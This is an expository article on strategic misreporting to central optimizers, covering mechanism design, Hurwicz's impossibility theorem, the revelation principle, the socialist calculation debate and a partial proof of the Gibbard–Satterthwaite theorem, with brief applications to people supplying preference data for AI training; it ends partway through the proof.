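# Strategic misreporting to a central optimizer, from economic planning to AI

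## What a central optimizer asks of people, and why they may answer falsely

Strategic misreporting means giving a decision-maker false information to get an outcome one prefers. It is a persistent problem for any central optimizer, meaning a planner, human or machine, that gathers information from many people and chooses one outcome to maximize a stated objective. Examples include a ministry that sets factory targets and an AI system that chooses one policy for millions of users. A central optimizer is a welfare optimizer if its objective is an aggregate, usually the sum, of its estimates of people's well-being.

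A central optimizer needs private information, which the person concerned knows but the optimizer cannot observe directly. Examples are how much a family would pay for cleaner air and how many tonnes a factory could produce at full effort. The optimizer therefore collects reports. A report is whatever a person tells or shows the optimizer about their preferences or capacities, and it is truthful if it matches the facts as that person knows them. The optimizer then computes an outcome from the reports. Even if it makes no errors in the calculation, the outcome can be poor, because it can only maximize what the reports describe.

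Economists call this arrangement a mechanism. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Elections and auctions are examples. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each person serves their own interest by doing what they are asked to do, which is usually to report truthfully. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced this concept in 1972.

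Many ordinary arrangements fail that test. When farmers share the cost of an irrigation canal according to how much each says it is worth to him, a farmer can pay less by understating its value. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954, of shared goods in general, that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to AI systems whose decisions affect many people at once. The reports are people's preferences about how the system should behave, and the outcome is the finished model's effect on each person's welfare. Anyone with influence over the training may gain by misstating their preferences, leaving the others worse off.

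### Three people and a thermostat

Ann, Ben and Carla share a room. Ann wants it at 18 degrees, Ben at 20 and Carla at 25. A controller asks each person for their ideal temperature and sets the room to the average, which is 21 if all three answer honestly.

Averaging makes sense for a welfare optimizer if each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal temperature, because the average then minimizes total discomfort. At 21, the average of their true ideals, discomfort is 9 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 16 for Carla, or 26 in all. If Carla instead reports 37, the average of 18, 20 and 37 is 25, which is the temperature she wants. Ann's discomfort rises to 49 and Ben's to 25, so the total nearly triples to 74. The controller has still computed the correct optimum for the three numbers it received.

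Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, use a heated building to make the same point about statistics. The sample mean estimates a population's average well unless the people supplying the numbers care what the estimate will be. Zhang, Lam and Wang (2014), in *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings*, review existing control schemes in which occupants vote by phone on whether they feel hot or cold, and point out that the designers all assumed honest votes. In their example, three occupants want 23, 25 and 26 degrees, and the one who wants 23 can lower the room's temperature from 24.7 to 24 by claiming to want 21. The example shows that occupants can gain by misreporting, but they did not investigate whether any had done so.

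Carla's lie worked because she had a stake in the outcome, some influence over it and some idea of the rule. If she had been leaving for the day, she would have had no reason to lie. Her influence was large because hers was one of only three reports. In a building of 300 people, with a form that accepts nothing above 40, reporting 40 instead of 25 would shift the average by a twentieth of a degree. The incentive to lie would then be small but not zero, and a person would lose nothing by lying.

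To bring the room to exactly 25, Carla had to know that the controller takes an average and what Ann and Ben had said. She could have gained while knowing much less, because any report above 25 and below 49 leaves the room closer to her ideal than an honest one does. She only needed to suspect that the controller averages and that the others like it cooler. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies the condition to AI training, treating the people who judge a model's outputs as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their judgments.

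Ann and Ben can reason the same way. If the form accepts any number, the three never settle, because Ann can always answer Carla's 37 with a number low enough to bring the room back to 18. If the form has limits, they do settle, and Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, worked out where. Each person calculates the number that would bring the average to her own ideal and reports it, or reports the nearest limit if that number is outside the limits. With limits of 0 and 40, Ann reports 0, Ben 20 and Carla 40, and the room is set to 20. This is a Nash equilibrium: nobody can do better by changing only her own report. Carla is worse off than if everyone had been honest, which would have set the room to 21. But if she alone went back to reporting 25, the room would fall to 15.

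The room's temperature also depends on the limits the form sets. If the lower limit rises from 0 to 15, then by the same reasoning Ann and Ben both report 15, Carla reports 40, and the room settles at 23.3 degrees. Whoever drew up the form therefore influenced the temperature, probably without realizing it.

The averaging rule also applies to larger decisions than setting a thermostat. French firms pay a training tax and may choose which schools and programmes receive it, so the split of the money between any two uses is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by what each firm pays. Renault and Trannoy's model predicts that most participants will choose an extreme. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to a single institution, although they may divide it. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, since a small firm might also pick one school to avoid paperwork.

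### Safe always, or safe on average

The strongest form of incentive compatibility is strategyproofness. A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report. Write f for the rule, x for a person's true information, x′ for any false version of it, r for everyone else's reports, and u for how much the person, given x, likes an outcome. The condition is then

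u(f(x, r)) ≥ u(f(x′, r)) for every x, every x′ and every r.

Carla's report of 37 is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that averaging is not strategyproof. Taking the middle report instead of the average would have stopped her. Wojtowicz and colleagues, following a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, give an equivalent description of strategyproofness that is easier to picture. With everyone else's reports fixed, a person can bring about a list of outcomes by varying her own report. The rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets her the outcome she likes best on that list. If the form accepts any number, Carla's list contains every temperature, but an honest report gets her 21, which is not the one she likes best.

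Strategyproofness is a demanding requirement, and much of the theory uses a weaker, Bayesian form. This form requires only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given her beliefs about the others' private information and assuming that they report honestly.

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a simple example. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a potential buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and considers the other's two possible values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, has them trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so receives $10 from a low-value buyer or $50 from a high-value one, which averages $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells nothing to a low-value buyer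 but receives $90 from a high-value one, which averages $45. He therefore expects to earn more by lying, and he can work this out without knowing which value this particular buyer has.

Myerson then fixes the plan by having the mediator sometimes block a trade. If the seller reports $80 and the buyer $100, they now trade at $80, but only five times in six. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $20, they trade at $20, also five times in six. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $100, they still always trade at $50. A seller who values the object at $0 can now expect $33.33 whether he is honest or claims $80, so he gains nothing by lying. However, one time in twelve, the plan prevents a trade that would have benefited both sides.

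The repaired plan is safe only in the Bayesian sense, because the seller's honesty depends on his not knowing what the buyer reported. Suppose he learns, before he reports, that the buyer has admitted to $100. Honesty then brings him $50, while claiming $80 brings an expected $66.67. Under a strategyproof rule, honesty would be his best choice even if he knew the buyer's report.

### Wrong answers that are not lies

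Reports can mislead even when nobody is being strategic. Someone who writes 25 on the thermostat form but would be most comfortable at 22 may be exaggerating to pull the average up, or she may never have found out what temperature suits her. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are on offer. The system infers a preference for Doritos, but the user might prefer healthier food and be giving in to habit.

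Other people know what they want but cannot express it in the form the optimizer requires. In the voting schemes that Zhang and colleagues studied, occupants vote on a seven-point scale from cold to hot, and software turns the votes into a temperature. Zhang and colleagues concede that the scale may not accurately capture what occupants want, even when they vote sincerely. A foreman who can hear that a machine is near its limit may have the same trouble when a planner asks for the spare capacity as a percentage.

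And some people answer carelessly. Labelers, whose judgments of model outputs developers use in training, get tired over long sessions. The Stanford chapter also describes a borderline case, from work by Jason Hartline and colleagues on peer grading. Under one scoring rule, a student could earn a 96% accuracy score by giving every paper 80% without reading any of them. That student is responding to the rule, as Carla does, but he wants less work and doesn't particularly want to change anybody's grade.

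One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the person would answer differently under a different rule. If the average were replaced with a rule that exaggeration cannot move, Carla would have no reason to write 37. The person who misjudges her own comfort would write the same number under any rule. Better questions, more time or a trial week at different settings might help her, but they would not change Carla's answer, because Carla already knows what she wants. In a large group, random slips tend to cancel, but lies cancel only if people on opposite sides happen to exaggerate equally, and shared habits do not cancel at all. An outsider usually cannot tell from a single wrong report which of these produced it.

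### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, a mechanism that asks people for their private information, and makes truth their best answer, can achieve any outcome that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium. A designer whose mechanism leads people to lie can therefore look for a better one among these truthful mechanisms alone, without searching the unlimited number of others that might use more rounds or less obvious questions. Allan Gibbard proved the first version in 1973, for mechanisms in which everyone has a best strategy regardless of what others do, and several economists independently extended it to the Bayesian case later in the decade.

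The proof starts with any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, in which a person with private information t sends the message m(t). A new mechanism asks people for t directly, works out the message m(t) that each of them would have sent, and applies the old rule to those messages. If someone reported a false t′, the new mechanism would treat her as having sent m(t′), which Myerson describes as, in effect, lying to oneself. She could not gain from this, because she could have sent m(t′) under the old mechanism, and m(t) would not have been her equilibrium message if m(t′) were better for her. So truth is her best answer, and the outcome is the same as before.

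A mechanism can make it safe for people to tell the truth by distorting their reports just as they would have done themselves, but the outcome is then the same as if they had lied. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Nobel Prize's account for general readers, gives the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika asks for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter offers less than it is worth to him. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, then in the best equilibrium they trade only if Peter values the piano at least $250 more than Erika does. They therefore don't trade if it is worth $400 to her and $600 to him. A mediator could ask both for their true valuations, compute the prices they would have named, and apply the old rule to those. Erika and Peter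 could then safely tell the truth, but they still wouldn't trade.

The principle is useful for proving what cannot be done. To show that no mechanism can achieve a goal, it is enough to show that no truthful one can. Economists used this method to prove that no voluntary arrangement between Erika and Peter can secure every trade worth making. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the principle guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, which may have other, worse equilibria that people could end up in.

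The proof also assumes commitment, the optimizer's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use reports. A person who reports truthfully reveals private information, and she is safe only if the optimizer uses it only as promised. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) studies a designer who can commit to the current rule but not to future ones. In one example, a seller who meets the same buyer again, as in online shopping, can use what the buyer revealed in her first purchase to set the terms of the second. A buyer who foresees this has a reason to misreport at the start, even if the current rule alone would reward honesty.

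Doval and Skreta recover a version of the principle by limiting what the designer, here the seller, learns. The buyer reports truthfully to the mechanism, but the mechanism sends the seller only a signal, which may leave him unsure of what she reported. The design must also ensure that whatever the seller does next is in his own interest, given what he has learned from the signal.

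## How Hurwicz turned the calculation debate into a question about incentives

The idea of incentive compatibility grew out of an argument about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that no economy can use its resources efficiently without the prices that competitive markets produce. He was thinking mainly of capital. If the state owns every machine, nobody buys or sells them, so a planner has no prices for comparing one use of a machine with another.

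Others thought a ministry could supply the missing prices. Enrico Barone had argued this in 1908, and in the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed a procedure for doing it. A planning board announces a price for every good, and managers answer with the amounts they would buy and produce at those prices. The board raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats this until supply matches demand. According to *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2015), Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that planners could even outperform a free market by correcting its failures.

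Mises and Friedrich Hayek doubted that any ministry could cope with so many goods at once. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, finds this argument unpersuasive. He asks how anyone can be sure, if an economy is too complex to analyse, that a market will find the efficient solution or that a planner will not.

Hayek made a better argument in 1945. He wrote that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know some particular circumstance, such as a machine that stands idle half the week. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. A planner would have to collect the same knowledge from the people who hold it.

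Neither side had a model of why those people would tell the planner the truth. Suppose one factory makes all of a country's ball bearings. Under Lange's procedure, its manager should treat the board's price as fixed and report how much he would produce at that price. But he can see that if he reports less, the board will find a shortage and raise the price. Hayek was aware of such problems, and wrote in 1935 that it was "pure illusion" to expect full competition from people who do not bear the consequences of their mistakes. But as Myerson points out, economists of the time could model how scarce resources limit a plan but not how people's incentives do.

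Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, trace the disagreement to two functions of prices. Prices show what is scarce, and they also determine who keeps the gain from acting on that information. If only the information matters, a board that announces the right prices can replace a market. If the gain matters too, the board must also give managers a reason to respond to those prices as it intends.

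### From communication to incentives

Hurwicz had learned from both sides of the calculation debate. In a comment on Kirzner's *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984), he recalled attending Hayek's classes at the London School of Economics in 1938–39 and Mises's seminar in Geneva, and he named Lange, whom he knew at the University of Chicago, as another influence.

Around 1960, Hurwicz began by separating the facts of an economy, meaning what people own, what they like and what they can produce, from its mechanism, the way it is run. A competitive market then becomes one mechanism among many. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, stress that Hurwicz also reversed the usual order of work. He listed the results he wanted and asked whether any system could deliver them, instead of starting with a particular system and studying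 its results. In his 1973 lecture, which appears in Arrow and Hurwicz, *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (2011), he explained that he used the word "design" to stress that the economic system was an unknown to be solved for, whereas economists had traditionally treated it as given.

At first this research dealt mainly with how much communication was needed, such as how many numbers people must send one another, and assumed that the messages were honest. That changed when Hurwicz took up Samuelson's 1954 remark that people gain by understating how much they value a shared good. Economists had applied the remark only to shared goods, which fitted their general view that competitive markets in private goods, such as bread or shoes, were efficient. When Hurwicz tried to formalize the argument, he found that private goods have the same problem unless each trader is too small to affect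 prices.

His 1972 theorem concerns an economy with finitely many people who own goods and can exchange them. It says that no mechanism can meet all of these conditions for every combination of preferences in a broad class:

- Honest reporting is each person's best choice, whatever the others report.
- The outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other feasible outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
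- Nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept what they started with.

The first condition is strategyproofness, which is what Hurwicz meant by incentive compatibility in 1972.

The piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose it is worth $400 to her and $600 to him, and she receives exactly what he pays. Efficiency requires a sale, and the price must be between $400 and $600 or one of them would be better off without the sale. Whatever price the rule sets in that range, one of them can gain by lying. If the price is $500 when both tell the truth, Erika can instead claim that the piano is worth $550 to her. A sale still looks efficient, so the rule must still arrange one, and it must now pay her at least $550. She can gain in the same way at any price below $600. If the price is $600, Peter can claim that the piano is worth only $450 to him, and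 the rule must then let him have it for $450 or less.

A designer can satisfy any two of the three conditions by giving up the third. A rule that forbids all trade gives nobody a reason to lie and leaves nobody worse off, but it forgoes every gain from trade. If everyone wants more of every good, giving everything to one person is efficient and impossible to manipulate, but the others lose what they had. A competitive market is efficient and leaves nobody worse off if people are honest, but they may not be. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Hurwicz* (Lancashire 2026), Hurwicz blamed the difficulty on "a fundamental conflict" between efficiency, incentives and decentralized information, not on economists' lack of inventiveness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite soon proved a related theorem about voting.

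### Two traders and a market-clearing price

Person 1 owns one unit of a good X, and person 2 owns one unit of a good Y. If x and y are the amounts of X and Y a person ends up with, person 1's utility is x^a · y^(1−a) and person 2's is x^b · y^(1−b). The numbers a and b lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much each person cares about X. Each person knows only their own number. A planner asks for both numbers, computes the price at which supply equals demand, and carries out the trades.

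A person with this kind of utility always spends a fixed share of their income on X, which is a for person 1 and b for person 2. Person 1's income is the value of her unit of X, so she keeps a of it and sells the remaining 1 − a. Person 2 sells b of his unit of Y to pay for X. Person 1 therefore ends up with a units of X and b units of Y, written (a, b), and person 2 ends up with (1 − a, 1 − b). The price of X, in units of Y, is the amount of Y traded divided by the amount of X traded, or b/(1 − a).

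Suppose the true values of a and b are both 0.5. The table shows the results when both people report honestly, when only person 1 lies, and when both lie. All utilities use the true preferences.

| Reported a and b | Price of X | Person 1 gets | Her utility | Person 2 gets | His utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 5 | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.67 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.22 |
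| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.30 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.30 |

Person 1 pretends to care a great deal about X, so she appears reluctant to sell it and its price rises fivefold. She gets half a unit of Y for a tenth of a unit of X, instead of the half unit she would have given up if she had been honest. Person 2 loses more than she gains. The result is also inefficient, because both would prefer that she have 0.7 units of each good and he have 0.3.

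Person 2 can also misreport. By pretending to care little about X, he raises his utility from 0.22 to 0.30 and lowers hers to 0.30. Both are worse off than if they had both been honest, but neither can gain by being honest while the other misreports. They also have reason to exaggerate further. The amount of X that person 1 keeps equals her own report, while the amount of Y she receives depends only on his, so a higher report is always better for her. At reports of 0.99 and 0.01, trade has almost stopped and each has a utility of about 0.1.

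The planner would have trouble noticing these lies. When both people lie, the price returns to 1, its value when both were honest. Person 1 also behaves just as an honest person with an a of 0.9 would, so the planner cannot catch her breaking a rule.

The example tests only one mechanism, while the theorem covers all of them. In the example, the condition that nobody should lose from taking part does not even rule out giving everything to person 1. Person 2 starts with no X, so his utility without trade is zero and this rule would leave him no worse off. The rule would also be efficient and strategyproof. The theorem therefore requires the mechanism to work for a broad class of preferences, including some that would let person 2 get some satisfaction from Y alone, so that he would lose by handing it over.

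### What a weaker requirement allows

After 1972, economists asked whether they could get efficiency by demanding less than strategyproofness. One option was to require only that the desired outcome be a Nash equilibrium. Efficient mechanisms of this kind exist. In a family of them that Eric Maskin introduced in 1977, each person reports everyone's preferences, including her own. If all the reports agree, the planner chooses the outcome those preferences call for, and the rules for disagreement ensure that people agree in every equilibrium.

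Postlewaite and Schmeidler would not want to rely on it because everyone has to know everyone else's preferences exactly, which leaves the planner as the only one who doesn't know them. They also object that one person's small mistake can change the outcome abruptly. In one design of this type, a trader who does everything right can lose all she owns because of someone else's mistake. In their own 1978 design, people report only how much of each good they want to sell and how much they want to spend on each. Small mistakes then have small effects, and with many traders there is an equilibrium close to the market outcome. But there are also equilibria in which nobody trades.

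The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Hurwicz's negative result extends to the weaker, Bayesian form of incentive compatibility. Economists responded by adopting a lower standard, incentive efficiency. A mechanism is incentive-efficient if it maximizes some weighted sum of people's expected payoffs among the mechanisms that give everyone a reason to be honest. By that standard, a plan that falls short of the ideal is not necessarily the planner's mistake.

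### When no trader is large enough to matter

Person 1 gained because her report moved the price. If there were a million people like her and a million like person 2, and she alone reported 0.9 while everyone else reported honestly, the price would stay at 1. She would keep 0.9 of her X and receive only 0.1 of Y, for a utility of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 she would get by reporting honestly.

Peter Hammond proved a general theorem along these lines in 1979. He showed that in an economy with a continuum of people, each a negligible part of the whole, any mechanism that is both efficient and incentive-compatible must produce the same trades as a competitive market. Maskin thinks this bears out Hayek's belief that only the market is consistent with people freely pursuing their own interests.

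Maskin also credits Hayek with anticipating a theorem about communication. In a market with r goods, each consumer announces how much of each good she wants to trade and needs to know its price. One amount is redundant because her budget fixes it, and one price is redundant because only relative prices matter, so r − 1 numbers are enough in each direction. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, and James Jordan in 1982, proved that no efficient mechanism can use fewer, and that any other efficient mechanism that leaves nobody worse off must use more.

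Both theorems assume that trades have no externalities, which are effects on people outside the trade, such as pollution. They therefore don't cover shared goods, where Samuelson first saw the problem. Hayek accepted that markets cannot provide such goods. Hurwicz, in his comment on Kirzner, adds that the theorem about communication can fail if larger factories produce more cheaply. In that case, there may be no efficient decentralized mechanism that uses a finite number of variables.

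Hammond's theorem is also only a partial defeat for Lange, because it restricts the outcome but not who computes it. If a planning board collected everyone's demands and announced market-clearing prices, it would produce the required trades, and in a large enough population nobody would have a reason to lie to it. That is roughly what Lange proposed, at least for consumers. The theorem counts against a planner who wants a different outcome from the market's, such as one that takes more from people with greater ability, because people can hide ability. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) allows the planner to redistribute money, but under its conditions the amounts cannot depend on what only the individual knows.

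People can also trade secretly. If a ministry sells bread cheaply to those who report hardship, others can falsely claim hardship or buy the bread from those who received it. Hammond (1987) studied mechanisms that must withstand such combinations of lying and hidden trade by small groups. Under his assumptions, everyone must face the same prices for any goods they can pass on to each other. Markets in those goods therefore limit what a planner can achieve, even if the planner never intended them.

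In real economies, each person has a small influence instead of none, and strategyproof mechanisms do not approach the market outcome as the number of traders grows. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain why. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had proved that, in a finite economy, a strategyproof rule that treats traders alike and meets a few other reasonable conditions can let them trade only in proportions fixed in advance. A rule that adjusted those proportions to how much people wanted to trade would tempt them to exaggerate. Because the proportions cannot respond to demand, the outcome stays inefficient no matter how many people take part.

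Córdoba and Hammond propose a mechanism that comes close to the market outcome without matching it exactly. It sets one person aside to absorb any mismatch between supply and demand, and divides everyone else into two groups. Each group's prices depend only on the other group's reports, so a trader cannot change the prices she faces. Small transaction fees help keep the person set aside from ending up worse off. Under their assumptions, the probability that anyone could gain by lying falls towards zero as the economy grows. They conjecture that no mechanism can entirely remove the incentive to lie and still approach the market outcome for all the usual kinds of preferences.

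### A manager on a flat wage

Large numbers help a planner deal with consumers, but the planner often depends on one manager who knows something nobody else does. Myerson looked for the simplest model in which a socialist economy would handle such a manager worse than a capitalist economy would. He took two models from Jean Tirole's textbook on corporate finance and found that the one about hidden information favours socialism.

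In an illustrative example, a project costs 100 and returns 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A good project succeeds with probability 0.8, for an average profit of 60, and a bad one with probability 0.3, for an average loss of 40. Only the manager knows which kind he has. He owns assets worth 10, which he can pledge to give up if the project fails.

In a competitive capital market, lenders offer good projects terms on which lenders just break even. They receive 122.5 after a success and the pledged 10 after a failure, and the manager keeps the rest. A manager with a bad project has a reason to pass it off as good, because on the same terms he would expect to gain 16.25 even though the project loses 40 on average.

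A socialist planner can pay the manager the same wage whatever he reports, so that the manager gains nothing by lying. If the planner wants to give him a positive reason to be honest, a tiny share in the result is enough. Suppose the manager gets 1 extra if a project he recommends succeeds and pays 1 if it fails. If good projects succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 30%, he gains 0.6 on average by recommending a good project and loses 0.4 by recommending a bad one.

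The flat wage works because the manager's only stake in the decision is his pay. It would not help with Carla and the thermostat, because she cares about the temperature itself. Anyone whom a central optimizer asks about their own preferences will likewise care about the outcome.

Even for managers, the solution no longer works once the planner also has to motivate effort. In Myerson's other model, the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager runs it carefully and 0.3 if he does not. Carelessness is worth 20 to him, perhaps as an easier life or as money he can divert. The planner cannot observe whether he is careful, so on a flat wage he will be careless. If he forfeits his 10 after a failure, the planner must also pay him a bonus of at least 30 after a success to make care worthwhile. On average that gives him 22 more than he would need to accept the job, leaving only 38 of the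 60 in profit for everyone else.

Punishing failure lets the planner motivate the manager with a smaller bonus. With a penalty that the manager feels as a loss of 22, a bonus of 8 is enough, and society's share rises to 55.6. To get the whole 60, the planner could appoint someone rich enough to forfeit 32, or force people to become managers without compensating them for the risk of punishment. Myerson concludes that a socialist economy has to accept inequality, coercion or inefficiency. He regards this as a formal version of Hayek's point that people who make decisions must bear the consequences of their mistakes.

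The reason to lie then also returns. Suppose a few managers are incompetent and can never do better than a 0.3 chance of success. If the planner uses the bonus of 30 without punishment, an incompetent manager who claims to be competent expects to gain 9 from the bonus and lose 7 from his pledged assets. Lying leaves him 2 better off on average, while the project still loses an average of 40. The planner cannot go back to a flat wage, because the competent managers would stop taking care.

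A planner may also face trouble when only the manager knows what a project costs. A manager who can do a job for 80 can ask for 100 and divert the difference, unless the planner rewards him for admitting the lower figure. Myerson compares this reward to a monopolist's profit and concludes that having several independent suppliers may matter as much under socialism as under capitalism. He suggests that Soviet planning may have suffered because planners did not recognize this.

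### Knowledge that nobody has to report

All these models assume that people know the facts the planner wants from them. Person 1 knows her a, and the manager knows whether his project is good. Economists of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, think this assumption leaves out the main problem. In their view, much of the knowledge an economy uses does not exist until competition leads someone to discover it.

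Kirzner gives the most developed version of this argument. He aimed it at central planning and the welfare economics behind it, but it applies equally to mechanism design. Suppose you need to speak to someone and think you lack his telephone number. You can plan a search for the number and weigh the effort against the benefit. But the number may already be on the list beside your telephone, or he may be in the same room, or he may be the wrong person to speak to. You cannot plan a search for these facts, because you do not know that you are missing them. Central planners have the same problem on a much larger scale, since they would have to know which of millions of people held the facts that mattered.

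Asking everyone to report what they know would not solve it. Kirzner quotes a later remark by Hayek that a person discovers what he knows only when he faces a problem where that knowledge would help. If so, even an honest person could not report all his knowledge in advance. A foreman might work out how to save a day's production only after a delivery failed to arrive, so he could not have included the solution in his answers to a ministry questionnaire the week before.

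According to Kirzner, markets cope better because wrong prices create opportunities for profit. If a good sells for less in one town than people would pay in the next, someone alert enough to notice can profit from the difference without anyone having reported it, and in doing so helps to correct the prices. Central planning removes that profit, and with it the process by which people find such errors. Mathematical economists usually give a different defence of markets, which concerns markets already in equilibrium.

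Hurwicz replied in a comment published with the paper. He accepted that knowledge is dispersed and that a large modern state is too big to direct production in detail, but he judged Kirzner's case for free markets "not proven". The theorems that show markets to be efficient apply only in equilibrium, and Kirzner had deliberately given up the assumption of equilibrium. We also can't assume that alert traders will always bring a market to equilibrium, because Herbert Scarf had constructed examples in 1960 in which even perfectly competitive prices never settle. Hurwicz added that ignorance affects firms and individuals as much as planners, and that economists already had theories of search and of decisions under uncertainty. He thought that advocates of planning were more likely to overlook incentives than ignorance.

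Hurwicz was right that Kirzner had not shown how well the discovery process works. Profits may correct some errors quickly and others never, and Kirzner conceded that economists know very little about how entrepreneurs notice opportunities. But search theory does not answer Kirzner's main point, because it describes people who know what they are looking for, and he had explained at length why that is not enough. Pointing out that planners and firms are both ignorant does not answer him either, because he claimed that a market, unlike a plan, gives people a reason to find and correct each other's mistakes.

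The objection also weakens the positive results of mechanism design more than Hurwicz's negative one. His theorem assumes that people know their own preferences perfectly and shows that the planner can fail even then. If people know less than that, the planner is no better off, so the negative result still stands. But when economists prove that a mechanism achieves the best possible outcome, they mean the best given what people already know. A mechanism that did worse by this measure might still lead people to discover more.

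Some theorists have tried to meet the objection by treating knowledge as something the system produces. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems* (2026), which builds on Hurwicz's programme, judges an economic system by how close its information comes to the best that its means of producing information allow. This removes the assumption that knowledge is fixed. But the theorist still has to specify in advance how people can produce information, and Kirzner could object that nobody knows beforehand all the ways someone might discover something.

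## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and what it rules out

Hurwicz's theorem concerns people who own goods and trade them. A similar difficulty arises when a group has to choose one outcome for everybody, as in an election. Suppose five voters choose between a, b and c by the Borda count. Each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. Three voters rank a over b over c, and two rank b over c over a. Option b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 2 for c.

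One of the three voters who like a best can get her favourite chosen by pretending to prefer c to b. If she votes a, c, b, then b loses a point and ties with a at 6, and a wins if ties go to whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no voting rule could prevent this, but they could prove something similar only for a class of majority games (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for every significant voting system that does not use chance. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently and published it in 1975.

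### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a rule asks each person to rank a finite list of options and then picks one winner without using chance. People may submit any ranking, and at least three of the options can win. If the rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial, meaning that the winner is always the same person's favourite among the options that can win.

The Borda count with an alphabetical tie-break meets the theorem's conditions and has no dictator, so it cannot be strategyproof. The same is true of any other such rule. A dictator in this sense is a voter whose first choice always wins, even if nobody, including that voter, has noticed.

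The theorem applies only when at least three options can win, because majority voting between two options is strategyproof. With two options, voting for the one you like less can only help it win. If a ballot lists ten options but the rule can elect only two of them, the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Ann, Ben and Carla each have one ideal temperature and like the room less the further it is from that ideal, so none of them would rank both 18 and 25 degrees above 20. The theorem doesn't apply to such preferences, called single-peaked, which is why taking the middle report would have left Carla no reason to lie. Allowing payments between people is another way to avoid the theorem's result.

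### Why only a dictator is left

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof that uses no advanced mathematics. The proof applies to strategyproof rules with at least three options, each of which can win.

Strategyproofness implies monotonicity, which means that if a wins and some people then change their ballots without moving a below any option it was above, a still wins. The ballots can be changed one at a time, so if monotonicity failed, some single change, from L to L′, would change the winner from a to another option b. Someone whose true ranking is L must prefer a to b, or she would gain by reporting L′. Since the change did not move a below b, L′ also ranks a above b. But then someone whose true ranking is L′ would gain by reporting L, which strategyproofness forbids.

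The Borda count fails this test. In the opening example, a wins when the voter submits the ballot a, c, b. It loses if she changes her ballot back to a, b, c, even though a has not fallen below any other alternative.

Monotonicity in turn implies unanimity, meaning that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Every option can win, so some set of ballots elects *a*. If every voter then moves *a* to the top, it still wins. Reordering the options beneath *a* never moves it below anything, so *a* wins however people rank the rest.

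We now look for the person whose ballot decides between a and b. We start with a at the top and b at the bottom of every ballot, so that a wins. We then go through the people in order and move b up each ballot, one place at a time, until it reaches the top. As long as b is below a, monotonicity keeps a the winner. When b passes a on somebody's ballot, either a still wins or b takes over. No third option can take over, because its position relative to everything else hasn't changed, so it would have won before the swap too. Once b is at the top of every ballot, b must win. So for some person, whom we call n, the winner changes from a to b when b passes a on her ballot.

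The table lists six sets of ballots. Each ballot ranks the options from best to worst, with dots for the options that don't matter. Rows 1 and 2 show the ballots just before and just after b moves above a on n's ballot.

| Row | People before n | Person n | People after n | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b a … | a b … | a … b | a |
| 2 | b a … | b a … | a … b | b |
| 3 | b … a | b a … | … a b | b |
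| 4 | b … a | a b … | … a b | a |
| 5 | … c b a | a c b … | … c a b | a |
| 6 | … c b a | a c b … | … c b a | a |

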